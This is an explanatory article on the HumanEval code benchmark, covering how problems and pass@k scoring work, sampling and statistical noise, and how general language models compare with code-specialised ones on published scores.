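# How general language models compare with code-specialised models on HumanEval

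## The HumanEval benchmark and the two kinds of model compared on it

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. All the problems are in Python, a widely used programming language, and a model's score depends on whether the programs it produces work when someone runs them. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released the set in July 2021. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. (OpenAI reused the name Codex in May 2025 for a coding agent, according to an update on the original announcement page, OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021). Here it always means the 2021 model.)

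Developers have since reported HumanEval scores for many other models, including some trained mostly on ordinary prose. A few of these prose-trained models scored nearly as high as models built for code, which raises the question of where the ability to program comes from.

### How a language model learns to write code

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens include common words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks and runs of spaces. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) measured about 0.29 tokens per byte in a large, mostly English collection, or just under 3.5 characters per token. Python programs contain a lot of indentation, and a tokenization scheme designed for prose wastes tokens on it. Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of spaces and needed about 30% fewer tokens for the same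 code, so token counts from different models are only roughly comparable.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute the probabilities of the next token. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. HumanEval scores exist for models as small as 12 million parameters (the smallest Codex) and as large as 540 billion (Google's PaLM).

In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The procedure is the same for a novel and a Python file. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, usually on narrower data. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning models from the GPT-3 family on another 100 billion tokens, drawn from 159 GB of Python files on GitHub, a website where programmers store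 and share code. Researchers also call fine-tuning continued pretraining when it is large and still trains the model to predict the next token. Fine-tuning on examples of requests with good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, whereas a base model has only been pretrained.

In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) offer a tentative explanation of how learning to predict tokens could teach a model to write programs that do what a description asks for. Programmers put comments in their code, so the training data contains many English descriptions followed by the lines that carry them out. A model that gets good at predicting what follows such comments has therefore practised writing code from descriptions. Comments are often vague, wrong or in the wrong place, so the signal is weak, and Nijkamp and colleagues think it takes a large model and a lot of data to pick it up. They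 did not test this explanation separately.

### What a problem looks like

Each HumanEval problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a short description in English, usually with an example or two), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. A unit test runs the function on a particular input and checks the result. The model receives the signature and docstring and has to write the function's body. Generation stops as soon as the model starts something outside that body, such as a second function.

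In one problem the function receives a list of strings and must return the longest. If several tie, it must return whichever comes first in the list. If the list is empty it must return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Here are two attempts, with the names changed:

```python
# Correct
def pick_longest(words):
    if not words:
        return None
    return max(words, key=len)

# Wrong
def pick_longest(words):
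    if not words:
        return None
    return sorted(words, key=len)[-1]
```

Python's `max` returns the first of several equally long strings. The wrong version sorts the strings from shortest to longest and takes the last one. Sorting keeps strings of equal length in their original order, so in a tie this version returns the last of the longest strings. Given "fig", "pear" and "plum", the correct function returns "pear" and the wrong one returns "plum".

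Codex made this mistake. Chen and colleagues printed eight of its attempts at the problem, and three were correct. Two of the failures handled ties properly but crashed on an empty list. A program must pass every test to solve a problem. The score that developers report most often, pass@1, is the estimated chance that a single generated program passes, averaged over the 164 problems.

Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple software interview questions, but the difficulty varies a lot. With one attempt, the largest Codex model had a 90% chance of writing code that passed when the task was to add one to every number in a list, 17% when it was to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when it was to undo a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

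Scoring a model means running thousands of programs that nobody has read. The usage example for OpenAI's public testing software has 200 attempts per problem, or 32,800 programs in total, and the software marks each as passed, failed or timed out. Any of these programs could in principle delete files or open a network connection. Chen and colleagues therefore ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that emulates the host machine's resources, behind a firewall that blocked nearly all traffic. In the public version, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the programs so that users have to find the safety warning before enabling it.

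### Why the authors ran tests and wrote new problems

In 2021 most researchers still scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The two functions above are almost identical as text, so if the correct one were the reference, the wrong one would get a high score, while a correct solution with a loop and different variable names would get a low one.

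Chen and colleagues argue that no comparison of texts can account for the huge number of different programs that do the same thing. They also calculated BLEU scores for the largest Codex model's output and plotted them for four randomly chosen problems. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. Four problems is a small sample, but the argument about equivalent programs doesn't depend on it. The researchers add that programmers also judge code by running tests. However, a program can pass seven or eight tests and still fail on an untested input.

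Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because a model that had memorised solutions to existing problems would score higher than its ability warranted. Codex's training data covered a large part of the public Python code on GitHub, which includes answers to well-known exercises. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that had supplied part of another benchmark, APPS.

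Writing the problems by hand gives limited protection, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee novelty. One of the 164 problems is to check whether a number is prime, and GitHub surely had plenty of functions for that before 2021. The protection also weakens with time. In its description of the dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI warns that the problems themselves are now on GitHub and will probably end up in later training data.

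### Which models count as general

A code-specialised model is either trained mainly on code from the start or is a general model given a further large stage of training on code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) introduced PolyCoder, which was trained from the start on GitHub code in 12 programming languages. Nijkamp and colleagues trained the CodeGen models in three stages. They first trained a general model, then continued training it on about 119 billion tokens of code in six languages, and then on 72 billion tokens of Python. They released a model from each stage.

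*LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, applies the term "general model" to models "not trained or finetuned specifically for code". Such models can still be trained on a good deal of code, and nearly all of them have some in their training data.

Nijkamp and colleagues call the models from CodeGen's first training stage "natural language" models because most of the training text is English, but that text also includes code. It comes from The Pile, an open 825 GiB collection that Gao and colleagues assembled from 22 sources. By weight, The Pile is 18% filtered web pages, 14% biomedical papers and 12% books from a single large collection, with smaller amounts of legal opinions, patents, film subtitles and other text. GitHub code makes up 7.6%, and another 5.1% comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where programming is one of the main subjects. Gao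 and colleagues included code because they had noticed that GPT-3 could produce plausible code although nobody had deliberately gathered any for its training data, and they hoped that a model trained on some would do better.

The share of code in training data has since grown in at least one prominent model family. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, put it at 4.5% for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, and describe adding code to general models' training data as an accepted norm. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025) still presents Llama-3-8B as a model trained on general linguistic data, with no explicit specialism. *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026) classes the GPT, Claude and Gemini series as general-purpose, and models such as CodeLlama, StarCoder and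 Qwen-Coder as code-specialised. This is the usual division, but it reflects what developers built the models for and is a poor guide to how much code they were trained on.

To find out what a model can do without training on code, researchers train a "text-only" model on data with the obvious sources of code removed. Aryabumi and colleagues started from SlimPajama, an open collection of 627 billion tokens, and deleted every document from GitHub and Stack Exchange, which left 503 billion. Some code probably remains, because ordinary web pages contain tutorials and worked examples. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that popular collections of mathematical text from the web incidentally contain significant amounts of code.

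### Code share, code tokens and Python tokens

Many developers train code-specialised models on The Stack, a dataset of source code at the opposite extreme from SlimPajama without its code. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) gathered 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 languages from GitHub, keeping only files whose licences allow reuse with few restrictions. Very little of it resembles a HumanEval problem. Python takes up 191 GB, about 6%, and HTML, the markup behind web pages, 746 GB. More than half of the data is near-copies of other files, and removing them leaves 80 GB of Python. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a second version is much larger, with about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 languages.

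A model trained on nothing but code may therefore have had rather little Python. The code share, meaning the fraction of training tokens that are code, can't show this. Neither can it show how much code there was altogether, because that depends on the size of the whole collection. Xu and colleagues worked out the actual counts for several early models (in billions of tokens; the shares follow by division):

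| Model | Kind | All tokens | Code tokens | Python tokens | Code share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | general | 420 | 31.9 | 4.3 | 7.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | general | 402 | 30.5 | 4.1 | 7.6% |
| PolyCoder 2.7B | code-specialised | 39 | 39 | 2.5 | 100% |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | code-specialised | 26 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Codex 12B (fine-tuning stage only) | code-specialised | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

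GPT-Neo, the general model, and PolyCoder, the code-specialised one, both have 2.7 billion parameters. The share of code in PolyCoder's training data is thirteen times that in GPT-Neo's, but PolyCoder was trained on only about a fifth more code tokens, and GPT-Neo was trained on 70% more Python tokens. HumanEval tests only Python, and Xu and colleagues suggest the Python count as one possible reason why GPT-Neo scored slightly higher. They also think the prose in its training data may have helped, especially technical prose like that on Stack Exchange. The Python count can't fully explain the result, because CodeParrot was trained on more than six times as much Python as a GPT-Neo model of similar size but scored a little lower.

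A general model could have trained on more code than a specialist, even if code made up a small share of its training data. If 17% of a trillion-token training set is code, that is 170 billion tokens, well above the 100 billion on which OpenAI fine-tuned Codex.

HumanEval comparisons can show whether a general model can match a specialised one at writing short Python functions, and how much more size and data it needs to do so. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, performed roughly as well as a Codex model with 300 million. GPT-J used its extra parameters not just for Python but also for predicting English prose, which made up most of its training data.

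## How pass@k is computed and how much a difference in pass@1 means

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a HumanEval problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For each problem, the model has some chance p of writing a program that passes, and pass@1 is the average of p over all the problems. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by having the model write programs and counting how many pass.

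The simplest way to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, is to generate k programs for each problem and check whether any passes. Chen and colleagues point out that this estimate can have high variance, since each problem contributes only a yes or no. They instead generated a larger batch of n programs per problem and calculated the chance that k programs drawn at random from the batch would include at least one that passes.

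### Counting the possible draws

Suppose that c of the n programs pass. Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k programs in a batch of n. A set has no correct program in it only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) sets like that. The share of sets with at least one correct program is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all problems. When k is 1, the formula becomes 1 − (n − c)/n, which is c/n, the fraction of programs that passed.

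If two programs in a batch of five are correct and k is 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures. The pass@2 estimate is therefore 1 − 3/10, or 0.70.

The shortcut of estimating p as 2/5 and calculating 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64 rather than 0.70, because it assumes the first program is put back before the second is drawn. The same failed program can then be drawn twice, and the repeat adds no chance of success. Of the 25 possible draws, nine contain only failures, and three of those nine are a failure drawn twice. Without the five draws that repeat a program, six out of 20 contain only failures, which gives 0.70.

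A single batch can't show which method is right, because the true p is unknown. But suppose p really is 0.4, so that the true pass@2 is 0.64. Batches of five will then turn out as follows:

| Correct programs in the batch | How often this happens | Estimate by counting pairs | Estimate by the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
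| 3 | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all batches | | 0.640 | 0.592 |

Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Chen and colleagues prove this in general with binomial algebra, but a shorter argument works too. Any k programs in the batch are k independent attempts, so every set of k has the same chance, (1 − p)^k, of containing only failures. The formula averages over all these sets, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

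The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, so a developer who used it could raise a model's score just by generating more programs. Chen and colleagues found that the error had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k. Pass@1 is unaffected because both methods give c/n.

### Why pass@1 and pass@100 differ so much

The three problems described earlier, on which the largest Codex model's success chances ranged from 90% down to 0.5%, show the effect of k. If those chances are exact, 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

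| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one to each number | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add up certain odd numbers | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Undo the cipher | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

With 100 attempts, a problem that the model solves one time in six counts as much as one it nearly always solves. Pass@100 has to be calculated separately for each problem. Using the average chance of 0.36 in the formula would give almost 100%, because it would treat the cipher problem as no harder than the rest. On the full benchmark, this Codex model scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100.

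A high pass@100 is of limited use without tests to pick out the program that works. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each, and 77.5% when the unit tests picked the best of 100. When they instead picked the program with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%.

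The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. *LLaMA* reports that the 65-billion-parameter Llama model scores lower than Google's PaLM on pass@1 (23.7% against 26.2%) but higher on pass@100 (79.3% against 76.2%).

### Temperature, top-p and stop sequences

Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, using a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 65%, 28% and 7% at a temperature of 0.8. At 0.2 they become 97%, 3% and almost nothing.

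They also used nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, with p set to 0.95. As Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) explain in *MultiPL-E*, this removes the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5% of the probability, and divides their probability among the rest. In the example, the second and third tokens together have only 3% of the probability at a temperature of 0.2, so the model always writes the first. At 0.8, it can still write any of the three.

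The best temperature rises with k because variety among the samples helps more when k is larger. At a low temperature, a model that writes nearly the same program every time might always solve problem A and never solve problem B, so its pass@1 and pass@100 would both be 50%. If it solved A 80% of the time and B 5% of the time at a higher temperature, its pass@1 would fall to 42.5%, but its pass@100 would rise above 99%.

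Chen and colleagues found the optimal temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 with a Codex model of 679 million parameters, but other models do best at different temperatures. Codex-S did best at 0 for pass@1 and at 1 for pass@100. Xu and colleagues found that 0.8 was already too high for the pass@100 of their largest PolyCoder model. A fixed temperature can therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

One remedy is to try several temperatures and report the best result. Xu and colleagues did this for each metric with four temperatures and 100 programs per problem. Chen and colleagues took the best of three temperatures for GPT-Neo and the best of two for GPT-J. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but with 200 programs per problem, random variation in the output moves a pass@1 of 12% by less than 0.2 points, so choosing the highest adds very little. With one program per problem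 and a score near 27%, taking the best of three equally good temperatures could add almost three points. In the 2021 comparison, any such advantage went to the general models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

The last part of the setup is the exact rule that stops the output at the end of the function, since a model may otherwise keep writing. When Cassano and colleagues gave InCoder, a code model, the first line of a function called "mean", it went on to write functions for the variance, the standard deviation and more. Chen and colleagues cut the output at the first unindented line starting with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or the comment sign `#`. This rule keeps helper functions inside the main function, because they are indented, but removes any that the model places after it, so a program that relies on one of those will fail.

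### How later evaluations changed the setup

Some later work kept these settings. *CodeGeeX* (2023) used 200 programs per problem, the same two temperatures and, for Python, the same top-p value. But LLaMA's developers lowered the temperature for pass@1 to 0.1.

Many others switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. This is the same as a temperature of zero and needs only one program per problem. Cassano and colleagues write that greedy decoding performs poorly in practice. However, *PanGu-Coder* (2022) tested a range of temperatures and top-p values on HumanEval with 50 programs per problem, and the best settings for pass@1 were practically equivalent to greedy decoding.

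Greedy decoding, however, changes what the score measures. The model either solves a problem or doesn't, so the score can only move in steps of one problem, or 0.61 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a simple example of how this can shift a score. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between one third and 100%. If it answers at random according to those chances, its average score is 67%. The same model scores 75% if it always gives its more probable answer, because it then gets every question right where its chance was above a half. Writing a program takes many tokens, so the effect on HumanEval is harder to predict.

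Instruction-tuned models brought a larger change. The original prompt is an unfinished Python function, which the model continues. A chat model is more likely to reply with an introductory sentence, the whole function and an explanation, and that reply would crash if run as Python. Evaluators therefore rewrite the prompt as a request and extract the code from the reply. *Ada-Instruct* (2023) tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer and asks for the code between a pair of tags. *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling* (2026) asks for the full function in a marked code block, generates one answer with greedy decoding, and runs the official tests with a ten-second limit.

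Whether a correct function counts can depend on the rule for extracting code from a model's reply. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar programming libraries, uses an unusually detailed rule. It takes the longest valid block of code marked as Python. If there is none, it takes the longest valid block with any other label, and failing that, an unfinished block or a reply with no markings. If none of these yields code, the answer counts as empty. A simpler rule would fail some replies in which this one finds code. For pass@5, the benchmark uses 20 programs per problem, whereas Chen and colleagues used 200.

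Scores for models with the same name vary widely across these setups. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*, Zheng, Ning and colleagues (2024) list GPT-4 twice, at 67% and 82%, and GPT-3.5 twice, at 48.1% and 68.9%. They label the lower figures as OpenAI's and take the higher ones from another paper. They don't explain the differences, which could come from the prompts, the way code was extracted or updates to the models. Depending on which rows a reader compares, GPT-3.5 can be anywhere from 33.9 points behind GPT-4 to 1.9 points ahead.

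This affects the survey's conclusion that the best code-specialised models outperform GPT-4 at generating code. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples is CodeFuse-CodeLlama-34B, whose score of 74.4% is above one of the GPT-4 figures in their table and below the other.

For models with publicly released weights, the reported scores in the survey differ less, and hidden updates are a less likely explanation for the differences. The code model InCoder-1.3B scores 8.9% in one paper and 11.1% in another, and CodeGen's 16-billion-parameter multilingual model scores 19.2% and 18.3%.

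Prompting can have a much larger effect. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) compared several prompting methods, including ones that have the model reason before it writes code. GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass@1 ranged from 68.3% to over 90%, while GPT-5's stayed between 94.5% and 96.3%. The survey by Zheng and colleagues also includes systems that have a model revise its attempts, such as LATS, which reached 94.4% with GPT-4. Such figures measure the whole procedure and shouldn't be compared with another model's result from a single attempt.

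### How much of a gap could be chance

Two scores can differ by chance even when the setups are identical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains certain questions rather than others that would have served equally well.

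People usually use HumanEval scores as evidence of a wider skill, writing short Python functions, so data noise matters unless they care only about the 164 problems themselves. Miller suggests treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Nobody drew HumanEval's problems at random, but this assumption lets us estimate how much the score might have changed with a different set.

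The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For one program per problem and an average score m, it is:

standard error = √(m(1 − m) / 164)

For a score of 27% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 164), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 20% to 34%.

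If an evaluator generates many programs per problem, 3.5 points becomes an upper limit on the standard error, because each problem's score is then a fraction, such as 0.17, and fractions vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. Miller works out the case where the problems' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one program per problem, two reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a benchmark of 164 problems, the standard error would fall from 3.9 points to no lower than 2.3, because more programs do not reduce data noise.

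Chen and colleagues' setup produces 32,800 programs, 200 for each of the 164 problems. The standard error should be calculated using 164, because 200 attempts at one problem show little about how the model would do on other problems. Using 32,800 would give a standard error of about a quarter of a point, which is too small. Miller warns against pooling the answers in this way and recommends averaging them for each question first.

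Lowering the temperature does not remove the noise either. It reduces prediction noise by making the output more predictable, but increases data noise because problems' chances of success move towards 0 or 1 and so differ more. Wang measured this on CRUXEval, another code benchmark. The total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it was prediction noise at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2.

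The standard error of the gap between two models' scores can be computed as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. PaLM's pass@1 of 26.2% is 2.6 points below that of the largest Codex model, a difference of about four problems out of 164. The standard error of that gap is at most 4.9 points. By this method, two models with scores in this range would have to be nearly ten points apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

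### Comparing two models problem by problem

That calculation ignores that both models attempted the same problems. If a benchmark contains many hard problems, both scores fall, and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each problem and calculates the standard error of those differences. The more often the models succeed and fail on the same problems, the smaller this standard error is.

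Suppose model A solves 47 of the 164 problems and model B solves 43, with one attempt each. The totals are compatible with very different patterns:

| Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 35 | 31 | 4.9 points | 0.71 |
| 41 | 6 | 2 | 1.7 points | 0.29 |
| 43 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.125 |

In the first row the models' successes overlap about as much as they would by chance, so pairing brings no benefit. In the last row A solves every problem that B solves, plus four more. The p-values come from a sign test, which uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to be solved by A as by B. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction.

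Even the last row doesn't meet the conventional threshold of 0.05, because four coin tosses all come out the same way one time in eight. With a single attempt per problem, a lead of four problems can't meet the threshold, however similar the two models are. The smallest lead that can is six problems to none, or 3.7 points.

Several attempts per problem make the comparison sharper. Wang uses HumanEval as a worked example, with models that score about 50%, and estimates the smallest gap that would be statistically significant:

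| Method | Smallest significant gap |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one program per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many programs | 8 points |
| Paired, one program per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many programs | 2 to 4 points |

These figures are for typical pairs of models and suggest that a gap of 2.6 points might just be detectable with the most sensitive method. That method needs both models' results on every problem, but most published tables give only the totals. A reader comparing scores from two different papers has to use the unpaired calculation, and the papers' setups may also differ. Wang notes that Meta's report on Llama 3 gives confidence intervals of around 7 points for HumanEval, but these are unpaired, and many of the scores in the table are too close to tell apart.

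Some recent work does use pairing. *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling* calculates its intervals with a paired bootstrap. This method draws 164 problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap between two methods on that set, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on the choice of problems. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for such tests and reanalyses a public comparison of many models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

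Published error bars may be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Other intervals and alternatives to pass@k

The standard error formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for it. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is an alternative formula for proportions.

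The Wilson interval is almost the same as the usual one for a HumanEval score near 27%, but the two differ more near the top of the scale. If a model solves all 164 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k because, they argue, it gives unstable rankings when the number of attempts is small. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems and checked how many attempts it took for a ranking to settle into its final order. On one set, pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8 needed about 70 attempts on average, and their own method needed about 44. On two others, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle.

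Their method starts from a prior assumption about a model's chance of success on each question, updates it with the results, and reports an average with an interval around it. They advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. If the prior treats all success chances as equally likely, the method ranks models in the same order as pass@1. The criticism therefore applies to pass@k with larger k, not to rankings by pass@1.

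Hariri and colleagues also test Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It favours models that solve a problem reliably, whereas pass@k favours varied attempts. On the three Codex problems above, pass@10 averages 63% but Pass^10 averages only 12%, and nearly all of that 12% comes from the easiest problem.

The method's intervals reflect only the uncertainty from a limited number of attempts, so they keep shrinking as the number of attempts increases. With 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, they would be a fraction of a percentage point wide. Two models could then have clearly separate intervals on these 164 problems and still rank in the opposite order on another 164 of the same kind.

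## Published scores of general and code-specialised models

Developers usually run HumanEval on their own models and copy other models' scores from earlier papers. The table below combines such figures for base models, so it mixes several setups, and gaps of a few points between rows mean little.

The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. Those for LaMDA and PaLM, two general models that Google did not release, come from *LLaMA*. Most of the rest come from three papers that introduced new models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes a general model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's code-specialised versions of Llama 2. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised model trained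 on The Stack.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Training tokens | Code tokens | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 12B version | general | 12B | about 300B | none added deliberately | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | general | 2.7B | 420B | 32B | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | general | 6B | 402B | 31B | 11.6% |
| PolyCoder | code-specialised | 2.7B | 39B | 39B | 5.6% |
| Codex | code-specialised | 0.3B | about 400B | 100B | 13.2% |
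| Codex | code-specialised | 12B | about 400B | 100B | 28.8% |
| LaMDA | general | 137B | – | – | 14.0% |
| PaLM | general | 540B | – | similar to LLaMA | 26.2% |
| LLaMA | general | 65B | 1,400B | 63B | 23.7% |
| Llama 2 | general | 70B | 2,000B | 80B | 30.5% |
| Falcon-180B | general | 180B | 3,500B | 115B | 35.4% |
| StarCoderBase | code-specialised | 15.5B | 1,000B | nearly all | 30.4% |
| PaLM-Coder | code-specialised | 540B | – | – | 35.9% |
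| Code Llama | code-specialised | 34B | 2,500B | 505B | 48.8% |

Some of the token counts are estimates. Almazrouei and colleagues list two smaller OpenAI models at 300 billion tokens, and the table uses that figure as an estimate for the GPT-3 models that became Codex. LLaMA's code count is 4.5% of its 1.4 trillion tokens, the share that came from GitHub. Code Llama's code count is 85% of its 500 billion specialised training tokens plus the 80 billion code tokens in Llama 2's data.

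### The first comparisons, 2021 and 2022

GPT-3 scored close to zero on HumanEval. The largest version in Chen and colleagues' size comparison, which had 12 billion parameters to the full GPT-3's 175 billion, solved none of the problems when given one attempt at each. GPT models about the size of GPT-Neo stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. OpenAI's researchers had earlier noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings, which encouraged them to build Codex.

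GPT-Neo scored 6.4% with less than a quarter as many parameters. The obvious difference is that its developers deliberately trained it on some code. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but it was an early sign that a small share of code in the training data can greatly improve a general model's score.

Codex gained far more from its Python data. The smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, scored 2.0%, while a GPT-Neo model ten times as large scored 0.75%. Codex with 2.5 billion parameters scored 21.4%, about 15 points more than a GPT-Neo model of nearly the same size. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-Neo performed about as well as a Codex model with one thirtieth of its parameters.

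PolyCoder scored 0.8 points less than GPT-Neo, a difference of little more than one problem out of 164. The standard error of the gap is up to 2.6 points, so neither model has a clear lead. Surprisingly, training only on code gave PolyCoder no visible advantage.

PolyCoder was limited by its small training budget as well as by the lack of Python in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained it for about six weeks on eight graphics processors. They stopped after 150,000 steps, less than half the default number, before the model had gone through its whole dataset. Its error on code outside the training data was still falling.

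Among the smallest models, the ones trained only on code did better. A CodeParrot model with 110 million parameters scored 3.8% and a PolyCoder model with 160 million scored 2.1%, compared with 0.75% for GPT-Neo with 125 million. CodeParrot did not improve with size. Its 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 3.6%, while a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion scored 4.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that prose in the training data becomes important in larger models. Another possible explanation is that very small models lack the capacity to learn both English and Python. The scores are so low that a difference of two or three problems can produce this pattern.

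Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token of unfamiliar code. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. On Python files, the larger CodeParrot did slightly better than GPT-Neo (2.95 against 3.00), but it solved only about half as many HumanEval problems. Predicting Python well may not be enough to solve these problems, because the prompts describe the task in English and GPT-Neo was trained on far more English.

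C made up the largest part of PolyCoder's training data, and on C files PolyCoder had a perplexity of 2.33, compared with 2.55 for Codex and 3.69 for GPT-Neo. PolyCoder might well have outscored GPT-Neo on a C benchmark like HumanEval.

### Larger general models, 2022 and 2023

General models improved mainly by becoming larger. PaLM scored 3.6% with 8 billion parameters, 15.9% with 62 billion and 26.2% with 540 billion. LLaMA scored 10.5% with 7 billion parameters and 23.7% with 65 billion. Its 13-billion-parameter version scored 15.8%, level with or slightly above LaMDA, which is ten times as large.

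More training also helped. When Google trained a version of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM for longer, its HumanEval pass@1 score rose from 15.9% to 23.7%, the same as the largest LLaMA model's. *LLaMA* reports that the largest LLaMA model outperforms the longer-trained PaLM, but LLaMA leads only on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with 37.7% against 31.2%.

Small general models barely improved between 2021 and 2023:

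| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Code tokens | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (2021) | 6B | 402B | 31B | 11.6% |
| LLaMA (2023) | 7B | 1,000B | 45B | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7B | 2,000B | 80B | 12.2% |

Developers had increased the total text fivefold and the code 2.6-fold, and the score barely changed. The setups differ somewhat, but hardly enough to hide a large improvement.

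Falcon-180B and Inflection-1, a model from the start-up Inflection, both scored 35.4%, the best score that Almazrouei and colleagues listed for a model focused on natural language. They emphasise that Falcon-180B nearly matched PaLM-Coder, a version of PaLM trained further on code, even though only 3% of Falcon's training data was code. The gap is half a point, less than one problem.

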